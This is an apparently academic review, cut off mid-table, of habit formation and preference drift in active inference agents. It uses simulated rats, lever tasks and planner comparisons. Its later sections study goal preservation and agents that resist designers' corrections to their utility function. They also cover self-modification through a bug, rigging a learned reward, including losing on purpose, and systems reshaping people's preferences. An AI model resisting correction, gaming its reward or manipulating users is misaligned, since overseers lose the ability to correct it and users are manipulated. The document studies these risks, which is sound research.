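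Friston and colleagues kept the reward in the same arm for 64 trials, and the rat developed a habit of reading the cue first, which grew more probable until the rat followed it routinely. The rat had needed the cue in the early trials, when it was unsure where the reward was, but it kept reading the cue even though the reward never moved. In another run, a rat that couldn't form habits began going straight to the reward after about 16 trials.

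At trial 48, the reward was devalued by changing the simulated rat's preferences so that the neutral outcome became its favourite. The rat kept to its habit, which grew stronger with each repetition. When the same change was made at trial 16, before the habit had fully formed, the rat switched immediately. It didn't need to sample the old reward again, because it could work out from its new preferences that the old plan was a bad one. It then formed a habit that suited those preferences.

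In a reversal test, the reward moved to the other arm after 32 trials. The rat went to the wrong arm four times before it returned to reading the cue. It still wanted the reward, and it persisted only because it had built up a strong belief about where the reward was. Its behavior looked like a habit but could not have been one, because habits were switched off in that run.

### Storing the result of deliberation

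An agent can also form a habit without counting how often it has used a plan. In *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* (Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo, 2019), the agent plans, then stores, or caches, the resulting probability of each plan in each hidden state. If a stored probability exceeds 0.9, the agent follows that plan without evaluating it again. Computing a plan's G again in the same hidden state is unnecessary as long as the rules of the world and the agent's preferences stay the same, because G stays the same too.

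The test used a larger maze with four possible reward sites. For 20 trials the reward appeared at one site 95% of the time, and for the next 20 it appeared at another site just as often. On average over 100 runs, the agent began to rely on its cache around trial 5. After the reward moved, the agent kept going to the old site for a few trials, then went back to deliberating, and was relying on the cache again by about trial 30.

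An agent that checks the cache before working out its current situation is faster but less flexible than one that checks it while evaluating plans. The first needed 0.0054 seconds of computing per trial, and the second needed 0.0083. Maisto and colleagues compare the first to someone who hears that the coffee machine is broken and tries to use it anyway.

The agent recovered from the move because the missing rewards made it uncertain which context it was in, and the cached probabilities depend on the context. A change in its own preferences would not create that uncertainty. If the agent stopped preferring the reward while the reward kept arriving on schedule, each rewarded trial would confirm the context, the cached probability would stay above 0.9, and the agent would not recompute G. It might discover the change only by chance, on one of the 5% of trials when the reward fails to appear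 and the resulting uncertainty makes it deliberate again.

Maisto and colleagues list fixed preferences among the conditions for their method to work. They also suggest that overtrained animals may ignore devaluation because they no longer monitor the context. That would explain why an animal misses a change in its environment, but devaluation can change only how much the animal values the food, without changing the environment's rules.

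### Repetition as a prior

*Balancing control* (Schwöbel, Markovic and colleagues, 2019) again models habits by counting how often the agent has followed each policy, with separate counts for each context the agent believes it has been in. The habit is the prior over policies, the goal-directed evaluation is the likelihood, and the agent acts on their product. The counts don't record value, but the agent's goals affect them indirectly by influencing which policies it repeats.

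Every policy count starts at 1/h, where h is the agent's habitual tendency. An agent with h = 1 and two levers to choose from starts with a count of 1 for each. If it presses the same lever 100 times, it develops a bias towards that lever of ln 101, or 4.6 nats. With h = 0.01, the counts start at 100, and the same 100 presses produce a bias of only ln 2, or 0.7 nats.

Schwöbel and colleagues gave such agents 100 trials in which lever 1 gave a reward 90% of the time and lever 2 gave one 10% of the time. They then swapped the probabilities for another 100 trials. The next table shows an example agent of each type.

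| | h = 1 | h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of the better lever in training | 94% | 80% |
| Trials after the swap until the agent believed the context had changed | 7 | 3 |
| Trials after the swap until it changed levers | 16 | 7 |
| Choices of the better lever in the first 15 trials after the swap | 7% | 47% |
| Choices of the better lever from trial 116 on | 92% | 78% |

Habit strength here is the measured delay before the agent changes levers, and habitual tendency (h) is a setting that helps to produce it. In 200 runs at each of several values of h, the delay grew with h. It also grew with longer training and less reliable rewards.

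The strong habit helped the agent whenever the world was stable. The model has no separate precision setting, but the habit had a similar effect by making choices more consistent. The habit also slowed the agent's recognition of the swap, because the agent treats its own actions as evidence about the context. Continuing to press lever 1 was some evidence that the agent was still in the context where it presses lever 1.

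The published version of *Balancing control* reports that the model also reproduces experiments on devaluation and on renewal, in which a suppressed response returns after a change of context. Researchers have since fitted the same counts to human choices. In *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, the starting count is a free parameter that sets how strongly a participant tends to repeat earlier action sequences.

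People seem to have more control over their habits than the basic formula allows. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, had 60 people press keys to match targets on a screen, with 600 milliseconds for each response. Over two days, each person completed 14 blocks of 480 trials. In half the blocks, the targets followed a repeating sequence of 12 positions, which made the key presses automatic. Occasionally two targets appeared at once, and participants could choose either one. One target gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. The next key in the sequence sometimes matched the better target and sometimes the worse one.

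Models in which the habit grew with repetition explained the choices better than models in which its strength was constant. Participants also suppressed the habit when it conflicted with their goal and used it when the two agreed. A single learned E can't do this, because it adds the same amount to a plan's score whether or not the plan serves the goal. An agent would need something more, such as a separate habit weight for each context.

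Engineers have adopted the same division to save computing time. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025) describes a system whose habitual actions depend only on the current state, while its goal-directed actions also draw on a plan of future states. Training reduces the KL divergence between the two, so that the fast habit imitates the slow planner. The habit reflects the goals the planner had during training, and would need further training if those goals changed.

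### When an outcome loses its value

Psychologists usually identify habits in animals by devaluation. According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, the most common method is to pair the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the animal ill. Researchers class the learned action as a habit if the animal keeps performing it afterwards, and as goal-directed if it stops. They generally run this test without delivering any food, so that the animal can't learn anything new from receiving it.

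The classification assumes that devaluation has changed what the animal wants, which may not be true of an agent that learned its preferences by counting. In one example, three agents can press a left lever for cheese or a right lever for nuts. Each lever always produces its food, and γ = 1. During training, only the left lever is available, and each agent presses it 100 times.

- The habit agent has fixed preferences that favour cheese by 2 nats. Its policy counts start at 1, so training adds a habit of 4.6 nats for the left lever.
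- The counting agent has no habit. Its outcome counts start at 1, so training leaves it with a preference of 4.6 nats for cheese.
- The plain agent has the same fixed preferences as the habit agent, and training changes nothing.

The experimenter then feeds each agent some cheese and makes it ill. For the two agents with fixed preferences, we can represent the effect as Friston and colleagues did, by rewriting C so that it now favours nuts by 2 nats. The counting agent's preference for cheese is nothing but a count, and the cheese it ate before the injection raised that count a little further. (If it also had a fixed aversion to illness it would avoid the cheese, but then counting would not be the source of all its preferences.)

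Finally, the experimenter swaps the foods, so that the left lever gives nuts and the right lever gives cheese, and makes sure the agents know this. The table shows each agent's chance of pressing the left lever in a single choice at each stage.

| | Habit agent | Counting agent | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training, with both levers available | 99.9% | 99% | 88% |
| After the illness | 93% | 99% | 12% |
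| After the illness and the swap | 99.9% | 1% | 88% |

Devaluation distinguishes the plain agent from the habit and counting agents, but it doesn't distinguish those two from each other. The swap does, because the habit agent stays with the lever while the counting agent follows the cheese.

### What an observer can tell

Before the illness, all three agents press the left lever nearly every time, so an observer can't tell them apart. Consistent choices don't show that an agent has formed a habit. Maisto and colleagues point out that active inference agents become more predictable as their uncertainty falls, even if they deliberate on every trial.

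People tend to assume that others are planning. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, participants predicted what a person would do after that person had repeated an action up to 20 times. They thought the habitual action was more likely after more repetitions, but even after 20 they put its probability below 50% on average. Observers with this bias would probably take the habit agent's behaviour after the illness as a sign that it still likes cheese.

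Friston and colleagues cite the complete class theorem, according to which any observed behaviour is optimal under some combination of prior beliefs and preferences. An observer can therefore always explain a habit as a preference. But to explain the habit agent's behaviour both before and after the swap by its taste in food, the observer has to suppose that it liked cheese until the foods changed places and has liked nuts ever since. A habit of pressing left explains the same behaviour without assuming that the agent's taste changed just when the foods were swapped.

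The swap is informative only if the agent has learned of it. An agent that still believed the left lever gave cheese would press left if it wanted cheese, just as the rat in the reversal test kept visiting the wrong arm. An experimenter can avoid this problem by offering both foods directly, in an unfamiliar place where the agent has no trained response. The habit agent would then usually take the nuts and the counting agent the cheese. With people, the experimenter can also vary the time allowed. Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work in which habits dominated when participants had to respond quickly and gave way to goal-directed choices when they had longer. Extra time would not change the choice of someone who actually preferred the cheese.

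Someone with access to the model can read C and E directly. They can also swap the counting agent's two outcome counts, which makes it change levers immediately. But no edit to C would remove the habit agent's bias towards the left lever.

The swap cannot reliably distinguish a habit from a preference if the counting agent also adds observations of its own position to its preference counts. After 100 presses, such an agent would prefer standing at the left lever as well as eating cheese, and after the swap these preferences would favor different levers. If it counted only its position, it would stay at the left lever whatever came out, as a habit agent would. The versions of Pepper that count latent states may have this problem, since a latent state can reflect where the agent is. Whether repetition produces a habit or a preference therefore depends partly on what the designer treats as an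 outcome.

### Conduct that outlasts its goal

When the cheese made the habit agent ill, its preferences shifted by 4 nats, but its presses of the left lever fell only from 99.9% to 93%. In 20 trials it would press the other lever about once or twice, which an observer could easily dismiss as noise. If the agent keeps separate habits for separate contexts, as in the model of Schwöbel and colleagues, the change would become visible when the agent entered a new context, and it would seem to have just acquired a goal that had actually changed long before.

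The old behaviour also outlasts the goal behind it for some time. If the habit agent keeps choosing after the illness, with the foods in their original places, each left press strengthens the habit while G continues to favour the right lever. A rough calculation suggests that the agent typically needs about 80 more presses before it chooses the right lever as often as the left. After that, the new habit builds up and the agent's behaviour comes to match its preferences. At γ = 4, the preferences would outweigh the habit from the first choice.

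The counting agent has no comparable correction. A habit agent that presses left for cheese it doesn't want is acting against its own preferences, and G counts against that action on every trial. The counting agent's G favours the cheese over everything else available, and does so more strongly with each piece the agent eats. In this sense, a habit delays the effect of the agent's goals on its behaviour, while preference learning can replace the goals themselves.

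If an agent learns both habits and preferences, an old habit can reverse a new preference. Suppose the agent has the habit agent's policy counts of 101 and 1, and the experimenter resets its outcome counts to 1 for cheese and 7 for nuts. It now prefers nuts by 1.9 nats, but it still presses the left lever, which delivers cheese, 94% of the time. Each piece of cheese adds 1 to the cheese count, so after six or seven presses that count has usually caught up with the count for nuts, and the agent soon prefers cheese again.

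## Would an agent protect its present preferences from later learning?

An agent has a reason to protect its preferences only if it can predict how learning will change them and judges the change by the preferences it has now. The simulated agents that learn preferences by counting can't make that prediction, so they do nothing to prevent their goals from changing. An agent that could predict the change might try hard to prevent it, or might seek it out, depending on which preferences it uses to score its future.

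### The argument for goal preservation

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives the classical argument that an agent would protect its present goals. An agent chooses actions, including changes to its own goals, by how well they serve the goals it has now. If it changed its goals, it would spend the rest of its existence working for something else. That future is nearly always worse by its present goals, so the agent refuses the change. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), which presents the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would work against what it originally wanted.

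Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to its own utility function, for example if it wants the stored function to equal zero for as long as possible. A utility function might take up so much memory that the agent deletes parts it doesn't expect to use. And in a conflict, an agent might gain by adopting a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and showing this desire to its opponents to deter them. None of these resembles an agent whose preferences change because of what it happens to observe.

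The argument also assumes that the agent has some ability to predict how its actions will affect it in the future. The Pepper agents of Sajid and colleagues lack this ability. Their planner scores plans under the current preferences and doesn't account for the preference update that will follow. Two plans that lead to equally good outcomes by the current counts get the same score, even if one of them would leave the agent with different goals in the next episode.

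Such an agent neither resists nor seeks a change in its preferences. It keeps returning to a patch of ice because it prefers that patch, and each visit adds to the patch's count. This may look like defending a goal, but the agent doesn't consider the effect on its counts when it decides where to go.

### Three planners

An example shows how much foresight would change. Suppose an agent has counts of 9 for outcome A and 1 for outcome B, so its preference for A is 0.90. It is travelling to a place where it will make 100 free choices between A and B. The easy route imposes 20 observations of B, which would cut its preference for A to 9/30, or 0.30. The hard route imposes no observations but takes extra effort. We can measure how much a planner minds the easy route by the most effort, in nats, that it would accept to avoid it.

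Each observation costs the agent its negative log preference, as in the risk term of expected free energy. By the present preferences, an A costs 0.11 nats and a B costs 2.30. For the free choices, let the agent look one step ahead at a policy precision of 1. It then chooses each outcome in proportion to its count, so on average it picks A 90 times after the hard route and 30 times after the easy one. (It keeps learning during the free choices, but this doesn't alter the averages.)

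The *blind* planner doesn't model how observations change its preferences. It assigns the 20 B's a penalty of 46 nats, but it expects to choose A 90 times whichever option it takes.

The *loyal* planner foresees the change and judges it by its present preferences. It also counts the 60 free choices that would go to B instead of A, each of which is worse by ln 9, or 2.20 nats.

The *adaptable* planner also foresees the change, but it judges each possible future by the preferences it would have when that future's free choices begin. After the easy route, each B would carry a penalty of only 0.36 nats and each A a penalty of 1.20, so the 20 B's seem to add little. The free choices would add 61 nats in total after the easy route, compared with 33 after the hard route.

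| Planner | Cost of the 20 B's (nats) | Extra cost in the free choices (nats) | Most effort it would accept to avoid the easy route (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 46 | 0 | 46 |
| Loyal | 46 | 132 | 178 |
| Adaptable | 7 | 29 | 36 |

Only the loyal planner behaves as Omohundro predicts. It would accept an extra 132 nats of effort solely to stop its later self from choosing B. It would accept the same effort to switch off its preference learning before taking the easy route.

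The adaptable planner still avoids the easy route, but only because a 30/70 preference is less definite than a 90/10 one and so harder to satisfy in the free choices. If the route imposed 200 B's, the agent would end up with a 96% preference for B. The adaptable planner would then score the easy route at 26 nats and the hard route at 33 plus the effort, where lower is better. It would even accept some effort to have its preferences replaced, while the loyal planner would accept 649 nats of effort to prevent it.

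Plans also have to be long enough for foresight to matter. If the loyal planner's plans ended with the last imposed B, it would behave exactly like the blind planner. The adaptable planner needs at least 60 free choices for the route with 200 B's to be worth taking. Pepper plans 15 steps ahead, so even if its planner could predict the update, it would miss most of the consequences.

A planner that is curious about its own preferences could have a different reason to accept the change. The 20 B's provide 8.8 nats of information about those preferences, which would count in favour of the easy route. A bonus for this information rewards a change in the counts whether or not the agent would want its new preferences.

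The loyal planner also protects whatever preferences it currently has, even those it acquired by accident. Suppose somebody forces it down the easy route and then tries to restore its original preference. Bringing its preference for A back to 0.90 would take 180 imposed observations of A, because the total count has grown. If another 100 free choices were to follow, the planner would accept up to 268 nats of effort to avoid this treatment, more than it would have accepted to protect its original preference.

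### Agents that can rewrite their goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) analysed the same three ways of judging the future in agents that can rewrite their own goals. In one version of their model, one part of each action affects the world and the other selects the utility function the agent will use from the next step on. The agent can make any change to this function at any time.

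The blind planner corresponds to what Everitt and colleagues call an ignorant agent. It scores its options the same whichever utility function it selects for later, so it is indifferent to that choice and may damage itself by accident. The loyal planner corresponds to their realistic agent, which predicts the effects of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. They prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, it makes only modifications that keep its behaviour optimal by the original function.

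The adaptable planner corresponds to their hedonistic agent, which judges the future by its future utility function. For this agent it is optimal to adopt a function that gives the highest possible value to everything. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface, which lets it set its own utility to 1 permanently. The hedonistic agent uses the bug, and in the worst case it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its new state. The realistic agent leaves the bug alone, because it can foresee that its later self would no longer try to win. (As they first define it, the hedonistic agent doesn't foresee that it will act differently after the change, as the adaptable planner does, but they note that the result also holds for an agent that does.)

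An active inference agent can't strongly prefer every outcome, because its preferences are probabilities and have to add up to 1. If it prefers k outcomes equally, it incurs a penalty of ln k nats at every step. The penalty falls to zero only when the agent prefers a single outcome with certainty and always gets it. An adaptable planner that could set its own preferences would therefore put all its preference on one outcome it could always observe, such as a blank wall.

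The guarantee for realistic agents doesn't apply to agents that learn preferences by counting their observations. Everitt and colleagues assume that modifying a goal has no direct effect on the world, so the agent can always leave its goals as they are. A counting agent can't do this, because its observations change its preferences and it can't stop observing. The loyal planner can only choose among futures in which its preferences change by different amounts. If every route leads it to observe B repeatedly, it will lose its preference for A whichever route it chooses.

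It is not always desirable for an agent to protect its present preferences. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers got the original utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent that is supposed to learn its utility function over time will have an incentive to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers its expected utility.

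*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives an earlier proof that an agent won't choose to modify its utility function, but the proof requires any self-modification to bring a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition, and their result covers an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily. Both results assume that the agent optimises perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak relax this assumption and find that small errors in the agent's choices can add up to a large loss of alignment.

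The reason is discounting. Suppose an agent multiplies the value of each further step into the future by d, a number below 1. A loss at step t then looks d^(t−1) times as large from the start. An agent that makes choices up to ε worse than the best one can therefore accept a modification that will cost it

ε/d^(t−1)

by the time step t arrives, up to the maximum of 1/(1−d) that it could still gain. With d = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss can reach that maximum by step 67. By contrast, if the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by 0.01, the loss never exceeds 0.2. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. Still, an active inference agent with finite precision sometimes picks a slightly worse plan, and a limited planning horizon hides distant losses much as discounting does. A loyal planner could therefore still drift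 through a series of changes that each looked harmless.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but not to preserve those goals. Once an agent has abandoned a goal, it can neglect that goal without failing to pursue any goal of its own. This objection doesn't change the arithmetic above, because the loyal planner avoids the easy route on its designer's instruction to score the whole future by its present preferences, and it applies that score while it still has them. The objection does undermine the expectation that any sufficiently rational agent would adopt this way of scoring.

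### Can an agent rig what it learns to want?

An agent that learns its goals while pursuing them may be able to steer the learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a learning process should have so that the agent cannot steer it.

A learning process is *unriggable* if the reward function the agent will learn is the same on average whatever the agent does, and riggable otherwise. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent's actions can reveal it but not affect it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones are influenceable.

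Their main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. Banking is easier to succeed at, so it brings a reward of 10, while medicine brings 1. Everything depends on what the child believes about the parents:

- If they are sure to agree, and the child doesn't know on what, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either of them reveals the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The chance of "banker" is one half whomever the child asks, but if the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career.
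- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks a career by picking a parent.

Riggable learning can make an agent do things that are bad by every reward function it might learn. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point whatever the career, the child still asks her and ends up with 9 points instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also trained an agent in a small simulated world where it knew both parents would say "doctor". It learned not to ask. Until it asked, its reward function was half banker and half doctor, so it went straight for the money and credited itself with 4.9 points. It scored −0.1 by the doctor reward function, which it would have learned by asking.

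Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing. Whether or not it does, the reward function is equally likely to favor white or black, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the reward because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

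The paper's definitions concern reward functions. We extend them here to the counting rule by treating the agent's preferences as what the process learns. By this standard, the counting rule is riggable whenever the agent has some control over its observations. Starting from counts of 9 for A and 1 for B, an agent that chose A 100 times would end with a 99% preference for A, and one that chose B 100 times would end with 8%. At a precision of 1, the average preference stays at 90% because the agent chooses in proportion to its counts, but an unriggable rule would give the same average for every way of choosing.

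The frozen lake is a milder case. Suppose the hole is equally likely to be on square 6 or square 8, and the agent doesn't know which. It has the same chance of learning to prefer holes whichever square it goes to, so its choice can't rig the result. The choice still influences the result, because on any given lake the agent would learn to prefer holes at one square and Frisbees at the other.

The counting rule becomes uninfluenceable when the environment imposes every observation, because the agent then can't manipulate its preferences. But the agent comes to prefer whatever is common, so an uninfluenceable process may still give it the wrong preferences.

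Whether an agent exploits a riggable process depends on how it plans. Armstrong and colleagues consider an agent that maximises the reward function it will end up with, much as the adaptable planner does. Pepper's planner doesn't account for its own learning, so it has no reason to rig the process. Its preferences can still drift a long way, but it doesn't plan to change them.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their proposed remedy with an agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now. This agent can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that somebody *would have* written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. Similarly, a counting agent could count what it would have observed on a fixed default route. A detour through 20 B's would then not change its preferences.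 But the default route would determine everything it learned, so if that route led into a hole, the agent would learn to prefer holes.

Preventing manipulation also conflicts with allowing correction. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. A designer who wants to be able to correct an agent's preferences later has to accept that the agent might find a way to influence the corrections.

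### By whose standard is drift bad?

The loyal planner and the adaptable planner can agree on every fact about the two routes and still disagree about which to take. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for AI systems that serve people whose preferences change, partly because of what the systems do. In its model, a person's state of mind determines how they evaluate events, and the system's actions can change that state. The paper calls a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by every reward function the person might come to have.

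Although their model separates the person from the system, the same ambiguity arises when one agent's preferences change through its own actions. In the example above, leaving out the effort, the easy route is worse by 178 nats according to the agent's earlier preferences. If we instead apply its later 30/70 preferences to both routes, the easy route is better by 44 nats, because an agent that avoided it would go on to choose A 90 times. (The adaptable planner, which would avoid the easy route, uses a different set of preferences for each route.)

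Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could pursue in such cases and find a flaw in each. An obvious one is to judge everything by the person's initial preferences, as the loyal planner does, but this can lock people into those preferences. If someone already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if his interest later fades, it will try to revive it.

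Serving a person's initial preferences can also harm them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it once he becomes one. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he is miserable and no longer has that ambition.

Judging each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment avoids this, but it gives the system a reason to make people easier to please. Suppose someone who dislikes conspiracy theories rates the first one at −100, but it converts him and he rates each later one at +100. Over any period longer than two steps, the system does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average reward after the change would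 be higher than the best average without it, a long enough planning horizon makes the change worthwhile. The adaptable planner follows the same pattern. With 200 B's, each free choice scores better after the change than before, so the route is worthwhile if enough choices follow. With 20 B's, each choice scores worse after the change, so no horizon is long enough.

The most cautious of the eight objectives permits an action only if every reward function the person might have rates it at least as good as doing nothing. This rules out any action that would harm the person by the standards of an earlier or later self, but it often permits nothing except inaction. The result also depends heavily on what counts as inaction. The rule keeps the agent on whichever route it would take by default, whether hard or easy. It can't leave the easy route because its later preferences would rank leaving below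 staying.

For an artificial agent, the answer is often simpler, because the preferences that matter are the designer's. A change is bad if it stops the agent from doing what the designer built it to do. If someone chose the initial preferences for a reason, there is a case for keeping them that doesn't apply to a preference acquired by accident. This approach is one of the eight objectives, the one that judges everything by a single privileged reward function. Carroll and colleagues' main reservation about it is that someone has to decide which function to privilege. That decision is a serious difficulty when the preferences belong to a person, but it is an ordinary part of designing a tool.

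This answer doesn't help with agents like Pepper, which start with flat preferences because nobody has specified a purpose. Even the loyal planner would have nothing to protect at the start, because it would consider a future spent on B no worse than one spent on A. It would have a preference to defend only after its first few observations, and chance would already have influenced which one.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the model of Carroll and colleagues but propose judging how preferences change instead of choosing between earlier and later ones. They argue that interaction with technology helps to form every layer of people's preferences, from momentary wants and practical goals to personal identity and lasting values. They think an AI system should influence these preferences only in ways that people endorse on reflection and that keep the preferences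 coherent, well informed and free of manipulation.

This fits many ordinary judgements about people. Few would call it a loss when someone comes to love opera after years of listening, even if their younger self would have been bored. But to reflect on a new taste, a person needs some part of themselves that the change left intact, such as a lasting value they can check the taste against. The counting agent has only one layer, so after 20 observations of B, it could judge its new preference for B only by the counts that produced it. Its approval would therefore be no evidence that the change was good.

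## What keeps preferences in place, and what does that cost?

The surest way to keep an agent's preferences from drifting is not to let the agent learn them. Most designers do this by writing the preference distribution, C, by hand and never updating it. Other designs let the agent learn some preferences but tie them to something experience can't change, such as a bodily need or a test of success. All of these designs limit the preferences the agent can develop, which does harm if the designer chose the wrong limits.

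### Preferences that never change

Even when C stays the same, it affects what the agent learns about the world. Torresan and colleagues tested this on a grid of nine squares with no obstacles. Their agents started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. They could see which square they were on, but they had no record of their past moves and had to learn what each move did. Each episode had five time steps, which allowed four moves, the minimum needed to reach the goal. Only six of the 256 possible plans reach it.

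Torresan and colleagues varied the agents' preferences over squares in two ways. First, they gave agents either a hard goal, which puts nearly all the probability on one square, or a soft goal, which spreads it out, with more on squares nearer the goal. Second, they either kept an agent's preferences the same at every time step or used a separate intermediate goal for each step to mark out a route, which they call goal shaping. They ran 10 agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes.

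| | Hard goals | Soft goals |
|---|---|---|
| With intermediate goals | All agents succeed from episode 8 onwards | Agents learn more slowly, with some failures even after episode 17 |
| Without intermediate goals | Success drops around episode 50, then stays at 60% or more in most episodes | Similar, but with a deeper drop around episode 50 |

Without intermediate goals, the soft-goal agents reached the goal 15% of the time and the hard-goal agents 14.2%. These figures seem to be shares of time steps. An agent can reach the goal only on the last of its five steps, so the maximum would be 20%, and the agents would have succeeded in about 75% and 71% of episodes, respectively. With 10 agents of each kind, a difference this small could easily be noise.

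The agents with intermediate goals performed better but learned less about what their moves did. They settled on one of the six successful routes, while the agents without intermediate goals eventually discovered all six. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the second group might cope better if something blocked a route, although they didn't test this.

The drop around episode 50 shows that fixed preferences don't guarantee steady behaviour. Torresan and colleagues trace such failures to the risk term of expected free energy, which can favour plans the agent has rarely tried. Suppose a hard goal gives the goal square 92% of the preference and each of the other eight squares 1%. A familiar plan that reaches the goal on its fourth move puts the agent on the wrong square three times. Each wrong square adds 4.6 nats of risk, and the plan's total risk is 13.9 nats. If the agent has no idea where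 a plan leads, it predicts all nine squares with equal probability. Each step then adds only 1.9 nats, for a total of 7.6 over four moves.

The unfamiliar plan therefore scores better, even though it probably fails. With a hard intermediate goal for each step, the familiar plan's penalty would be only 0.3 nats, and it would score much better than the unfamiliar one. The agents without intermediate goals still succeeded most of the time, partly because they added up the probabilities of all the plans that began with each action and took the action with the highest total, rather than following the best-scoring plan.

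A preference for the final goal alone also makes planning take more computation. Paul and colleagues describe a maze whose goal is eight steps away. An agent that prefers only the goal square has to plan all eight steps before it can tell a good first move from a bad one. If its preferences rise gradually towards the goal, it only has to plan four. With four possible actions at each step, that reduces the number of plans from 65,536 to 256, but somebody has to supply the more detailed preferences.

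### Fixed preferences above learned ones

To keep an agent from getting used to hunger, a designer might fix only a few preferences, such as those against pain or damage, and let the agent learn the rest. But a fixed preference can still stop influencing what the agent does, because the learned preferences grow.

In the dark-room example, eight steps locked in the dark were enough for an agent with initially flat preferences over ten outcomes to rate staying as highly as leaving. Suppose the agent also has a fixed preference for being fed over being hungry, worth 3 nats per step, and can eat only outside. It then takes 180 steps in the dark before the agent would rather stay and go hungry. If the fixed preference is worth 8 nats per step, it takes about 26,800. The preference against hunger never weakens, but the learned preference for darkness eventually outweighs it.

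One solution is to cap the learned preferences, for example by limiting how high any count can go. Another is to rule out plans that lead to certain outcomes before comparing the rest, so that no learned preference can outweigh the ban. Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) do something similar in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, with an agent that plays a small ball-and-paddle arcade game. They argue that punishment is more than negative reward, because it marks states the agent should never be found in, whereas reward marks states it is likely to revisit.

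Their agent first removes every transition into a state known to bring punishment, then works backwards from the rewarded states to find the shortest path to one of them. It learns how the game works, but the designer sets the rewards and punishments. The paper therefore shows how a ban can work, but doesn't test whether it would restrain an agent that also learned its preferences by counting. None of the simulations described so far combines a ban with preferences learned this way.

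A ban of this kind has several drawbacks:

- The agent learns that a state is costly by observing the punishment, so it may have to suffer each kind of harm once. That is too late if the harm is fatal.
- If every path to the goal leads through a banned state, the agent has no acceptable plan, even when the harm would be slight and the goal important.
- The ban doesn't give the agent anything worthwhile to do. The agents that stared at the grey wall would not have broken any sensible safety rule.

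The way this agent learns could also narrow its knowledge. It first acts at random to discover the structure of the game. After that, it adds counts only from stretches of play that contain at least one reward, and it discards states from which it can't get back to a rewarded one. The resulting model is compact but contains little about situations the designer didn't reward. If the designer later changed the reward, the agent might have to relearn what it had discarded.

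### Preferences learned towards an outside goal

An agent can also learn its preferences from something more informative than how often it observes each outcome. Shin, Kim and Hwang, for example, propose that the agent learn them from experts. Its preferences can then change a great deal in training, but the experts' goals determine what those preferences should become.

Paul and colleagues' rule, in which desirability spreads backwards from a rewarded goal, relies on a reward instead. An agent that has learned these graded preferences needs to plan only one step ahead. The learning rate falls over time as

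η_t = e/(e + t)

where t is the time step and e is a constant the designer tunes. If e is 1, a new observation gets a weight of 1/(1 + t), which is exactly the weight it would get from a Dirichlet distribution with a total count of t. The preferences therefore become harder to change as the agent gets older, as they do under the counting rule, but what they become depends on the reward.

Learned preferences let this agent plan only one step ahead, but its performance suffered. Paul and colleagues compared it with an agent that puts all its preference on the goal as soon as the goal is found, then plans up to 80 steps by working backwards from the last one. When the goal stayed in one place, the long-range planner did about as well as Dyna-Q, a standard reinforcement learning method. The one-step agent improved with practice but still did worse.

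Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *R-AIF*, apply the idea to simulated robots that see only images and receive reward only rarely. They train a neural network to predict the states the agent should aim for next. The network starts from a small set of demonstrations and then learns from the agent's own episodes, in three steps:

1. An external test marks the episode as a success or a failure.
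2. Each time step gets a score, positive in a successful episode and negative in a failed one. The score is strongest at the success itself, or at the end of a failed episode, and fades towards the start.
3. Training moves the network's preferred states closer to those with positive scores and away from those with negative scores.

The agent then chooses actions that lead to high predicted reward and to states that resemble the preferred ones, while accounting for uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues report that it earned more reward and succeeded more often than the leading methods they tested, including DreamerV3, a later version of the system Pepper was built on. Since the agent also pursues reward directly, we can't tell from that comparison alone how much the learned preferences contributed.

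Under this rule, if the external test counted only reaching the Frisbee as a success, an agent that spent 12 steps in the frozen lake's hole would fail the episode, and those steps would push its preferences away from the hole. The counting rule would instead add 12 counts in the hole's favour.

These designs differ in what they leave to the agent.

| Design | What the agent learns | What stays fixed |
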